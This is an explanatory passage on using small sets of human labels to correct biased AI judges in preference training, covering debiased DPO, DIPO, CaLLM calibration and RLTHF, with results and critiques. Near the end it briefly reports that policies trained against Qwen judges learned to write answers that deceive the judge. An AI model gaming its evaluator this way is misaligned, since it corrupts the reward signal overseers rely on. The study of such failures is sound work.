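$$L_{\text{DDPO}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\pi,\tilde z_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big[\ell_i(\pi,\tilde z_i)-\ell_i(\pi,z_i)\big].$$

When the judge and the person agree, the two losses in the brackets cancel. When they disagree, the correction adds to the loss the policy's implied reward for the judge's choice minus its implied reward for the person's choice. Lowering the loss therefore moves the policy toward the person's choice.

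For the two summaries about the kittens, training on the judge's labels alone stops when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.8$. The correction adds $0.1\Delta$ to the average loss, so training stops when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.7$, which is people's preference probability. The correction doesn't depend on why the judge was wrong, so with enough human labels it would remove a bias toward length as well as random errors.

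With few human labels, the correction could overshoot. The added term keeps falling as the policy ranks the person's choice higher, so a policy flexible enough to treat each pair separately can lower the loss without limit. With 10,000 AI labels and 500 human ones, each pair in the small set also counts 20 times as much as a pair in the large one, which magnifies the annotator's mistakes by the same factor. Stopping training early should limit the damage.

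#### The weights

The weight of a pair depends on how likely the two models were to write its answers:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{AI set}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human set}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI set}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human set}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

If the model behind the AI-labelled set was twice as likely to write each answer as the model behind the human-labelled set, the pair gets a weight of 4. Weights can become very large for long answers, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first model gives every token of two 100-token answers a probability 5% higher than the second, the weight is about 17,000. A few pairs could then determine almost the whole correction. Having people label pairs from the large set avoids the problem, because all the weights are then 1. Xia and colleagues did this in their main tests of debiased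 DPO, so those tests show little about how well the weights work.

#### The error bound

Under some assumptions, Xia and colleagues prove that the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w-w\rVert\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the error from the limited number of AI labels, and it grows with $v$, a measure of how flexible the policies are. The second is the error from having few human labels, and it shrinks with $\nu$, the rate at which the judge and people disagree. The third comes from wrong weights $\hat w$ and is zero if the developer knows the true ones. All three grow as the KL coefficient $\beta$ shrinks, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further in response to a mistaken reward.

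The first two terms of the bound are equal when $n=\nu N$, so with 10,000 AI labels and 25% disagreement, human labels are the main source of error until there are about 2,500 of them. But the bound can't be used to calculate how many labels are enough, because it includes an unspecified constant and divides by $\epsilon$, which can be no larger than the smallest probability that the reference policy gives any answer. For a language model, that probability is close to zero.

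Xia and colleagues also take the second term to mean that an accurate judge increases the effective number of human labels. With human labels alone the term would be $\sqrt{v/n}$, so 25% disagreement appears to make each human label count as four. This is too optimistic, because in the worked example the same disagreement rate brought no gain until the judge got less weight. The bound leaves out constants, including the variance of a yes-or-no human label, which is at most 0.25. A correction with a variance of about 0.25 per pair is therefore no more precise than the labels themselves.

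### How well the correction worked

Xia and colleagues tested debiased DPO on small models. In the main tests, the "AI" labels were the true labels with 40% flipped at random. A random fifth of the pairs also kept their true labels. The researchers compared the corrected policy with one trained on the uncorrected mixture, in which about a third of the labels were wrong, and with one trained on all the true labels. The table shows how often each policy won:

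| Task | Starting model | Uncorrected | Corrected | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, temperature 0.1 | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, temperature 1 | 30.2% | 45.5% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 49.5% | 59.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |

For film reviews, an answer wins if a sentiment classifier scores it as more positive than the starting model's answer. GPT-4o mini supplied the true labels for this task. For summaries and dialogue, people supplied the true labels, and GPT-4o mini compared each policy's answers with reference answers. No human raters judged the trained policies.

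The correction recovered between 77% and 100% of the performance lost to the flipped labels. In two rows, the corrected policy beat the one trained on all the true labels, probably by chance.

Random flips are the easiest errors to correct, though, because a developer who knows the flip rate can undo them without human labels. In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' similar test, the corrected loss reached an average sentiment score of 0.99 without clean labels, while debiased DPO reached 0.97 with clean labels for a fifth of the pairs. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* also presents noise-correcting losses for reward models and DPO that need no clean labels. None of these methods could remove a shared bias without clean labels.

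The main comparisons also leave out a policy trained only on the fifth of pairs with true labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that a label with a 40% chance of being flipped is worth about 1/25 of a clean one. There were four such labels for every true one, so they added only about 16% to the information in the true labels. A policy trained on the true labels alone might have done about as well as the corrected one and been simpler to train.

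#### A real judge's errors

In one further dialogue experiment, the errors came from a real judge, Qwen3-1.7B, which supplied the AI labels. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B stood in for people, both in labelling and in comparing the finished policies. The two models disagreed on 37.6% of pairs, close to the 40% in the main tests. At temperature 0.1, the policy won 72.3% of the time without the correction, 79.1% with it, and 83.7% when trained on the larger model's labels for every pair.

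The correction therefore recovered 60% of the loss, compared with 92% on dialogue with random flips. A real judge's errors may be harder to correct because they follow patterns, and a small sample may miss some of them. But the answers and the evaluator also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The two judges also come from the same family and probably share biases that comparing them would not reveal.

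#### Estimating preferences without a reward

Xia and colleagues propose a second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), which doesn't assume that preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates the probability that people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference policy's, and trains the policy to raise that probability under a KL penalty, without learning a reward. At each step, the current policy writes one answer to a prompt and the reference policy writes two. The judge estimates the probability that the current policy's answer beats each of the other two. The method then subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias, calculated from the pairs with human labels and weighted to match the current policy.

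The method's error bound depends on the judge's error only through its product with the error in the weights, which is small if either error is small. But the proof that the method makes the best possible use of the labels assumes that the judge's probabilities approach people's as the amount of data grows. A judge with a fixed bias, which is the main reason for wanting a correction, doesn't meet that assumption.

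DIPO's results were more modest than debiased DPO's. On film reviews, the correction raised the win rate from 79.9% to 87.4%, or to 89.6% when the human labels were given extra weight. Training on all true labels gave 96.4%. The choice of training method mattered about as much as the correction. On summaries, an uncorrected method that trained on the existing pairs had a win rate of 73.1% at temperature 0.1, slightly higher than DIPO's 71.7%.

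### Recalibrating the judge for many groups at once

A developer can also use human labels to correct the judge's probabilities before training. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, which can't remove a bias. Suppose a judge assigns 80% probability to its choice on many pairs, but people agree with it 65% of the time when it picks the longer answer and 95% of the time when it picks the shorter one. If both cases are equally common, people agree 80% of the time overall, so the judge looks calibrated.

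Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right at every level of confidence within every group in a large collection. Here it would change the judge's 80% to 65% or 95%, depending on which answer is longer. Classical procedures start from the judge's probabilities, find a group where they are too high or too low, adjust them for that group, and repeat.

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to AI judges. Its method, CaLLM, searches for groups with systematic errors without needing a list of biases. It uses the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, taken from a language model's internal representation. The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta.

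On five datasets, CaLLM reduced the largest calibration error among groups by a median of 64% when groups were defined by answer order, 60% when defined by length, and 46% when defined by whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. The best results from other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. The judge's accuracy in predicting people's choices also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. On a set of safety-related prompts, it rose from 63% to 69%.

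Part of this advantage comes from the human labels, which several of the competing methods don't use. CaLLM also needs many of them. The researchers fitted it on four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the rest, and the remaining error was much larger on small datasets:

| Dataset | Labelled pairs | Remaining error by answer order | With the order groups named |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU, safety prompts | 73,900 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
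| Arena votes | 53,800 | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| PPE, multilingual votes | 10,200 | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 13.4% | 12.5% |

Some of the trend probably comes from noise in the test, which also grows as the dataset shrinks. On RewardBench, two older methods that only rearrange the answers in the prompt left less position bias than CaLLM did.

The last column shows the benefit of telling the method which groups to check, which for length reduced the remaining error by another 32% on average. A developer with only a few hundred human labels should therefore probably test for known biases instead of searching for unknown ones. The biased judge in the earlier two-judge example was 20 points more accurate when the better answer was longer than when it was shorter. A hundred human labels for each case would measure that difference with a standard error of about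 5.5 points, small enough to detect it.

The method would miss any bias that the summary of the two answers doesn't capture, and its guarantee is weak for rare groups. The researchers didn't train a policy on the corrected labels. In theory, training on them should reduce the length bonus in the learned reward to the size implied by people's own choices.

### Sending selected pairs to people

A developer can ask people to label the pairs where the AI judge is most likely to be wrong, rather than a random sample. *RLTHF*, a method Xu and colleagues developed at Microsoft, has a general-purpose model label every pair and then trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model learns the patterns that most labels share, so an AI label is more likely to be wrong if the reward model can't reproduce it or strongly contradicts it.

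The method automatically flips the AI labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label the next most suspicious pairs. A new reward model then trains on those human labels, repeated several times to give them more influence, and on the AI labels that the previous model confidently reproduced. It leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between. After a few rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

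GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate on dialogue and 78.8% on summaries. With human labels for 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs, the reward models reached 89.6% and 88.0%. The researchers then used DPO to train policies on the new labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared them with a supervised baseline:

| Labels used for training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
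| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only, after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Simply adding human labels to the AI ones did little. Without the repetition and the removal of doubtful pairs, accuracy on dialogue after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Accuracy was 75.7% when the method used no human labels, so it needed those too.

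The savings would probably be smaller with real annotators. Xu and colleagues cleaned the human labels by reversing every one that contradicted a reward model trained on them. The labels for the selected pairs were therefore unusually consistent and followed a pattern that a reward model could learn. Reward models trained on the original labels for these tasks reach accuracies below 80%, not 90%. Many pairs that are hard for a reward model also divide people, and one person's vote on such a pair is weak evidence of what most people prefer.

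Selection also tends to miss systematic bias. If a judge consistently favours long answers, a reward model trained on its labels learns the same preference and predicts those labels with high confidence. The method then treats those pairs as the most reliable and keeps their labels without human review. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the confident pairs, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data. That check would reveal a judge that had misunderstood the task, but probably not one with a moderate bias toward long answers.

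A developer also can't use the selected pairs to correct a win rate in the usual way. If the judge is wrong on 60% of the suspicious pairs but 25% overall, subtracting the error measured on the suspicious pairs overcorrects the win rate. One solution is to give every pair some known chance of selection and weight each human label by the inverse of that chance. A simpler one is to have people label a few hundred randomly chosen pairs to measure bias, then spend the rest of the budget on suspicious pairs.

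### What human labels cannot repair

All of these methods are based on the judge's errors on existing answers, but training makes the policy write new ones. Policies trained against Qwen judges, for example, learned to write answers that deceive the judge. If the labelled pairs include no answers of this kind, no correction based on those pairs can lower the scores such answers receive.

DIPO's weights are meant to keep up with the policy, but they can only give more influence to answers that people have already labelled. The effective number of labels is roughly

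$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If training has made ten of 500 labelled pairs much more typical of the policy, so that they have weights of 50 while the other 490 have weights of 0.1, the 500 labels are about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. Xia and colleagues clip extreme weights, which keeps the estimate stable but corrects the judge least on the answers the policy now writes most. In their theory, they avoid this issue by assuming the weights stay within fixed limits.

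New human labels solve more of this problem than better statistics do. At 67 cents each, 500 labels for the policy's current answers cost about $335, so a developer could afford to collect them several times during training. Each set would show whether the judge's bias had grown since the last check, although the policy can change a lot between checks.

Human biases are harder to deal with, because every method here treats human choices as correct. If people choose padded or flattering answers, the corrected loss trains the policy to write them. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* warns that its probabilities inherit the flaws of the human labels. A small set of labels can make this worse, because if 500 labels come from five annotators, the correction replaces the judge's preferences with those of five people.

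The developer can at least choose whose judgment to use as the standard. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowd workers. A developer could therefore collect cheap labels from crowd workers and correct them with a small number from experts. The same limit on savings would apply. If crowd workers agree with experts 75% of the time, adding their labels to 500 expert labels would be at most as useful as having about 667 expert labels.
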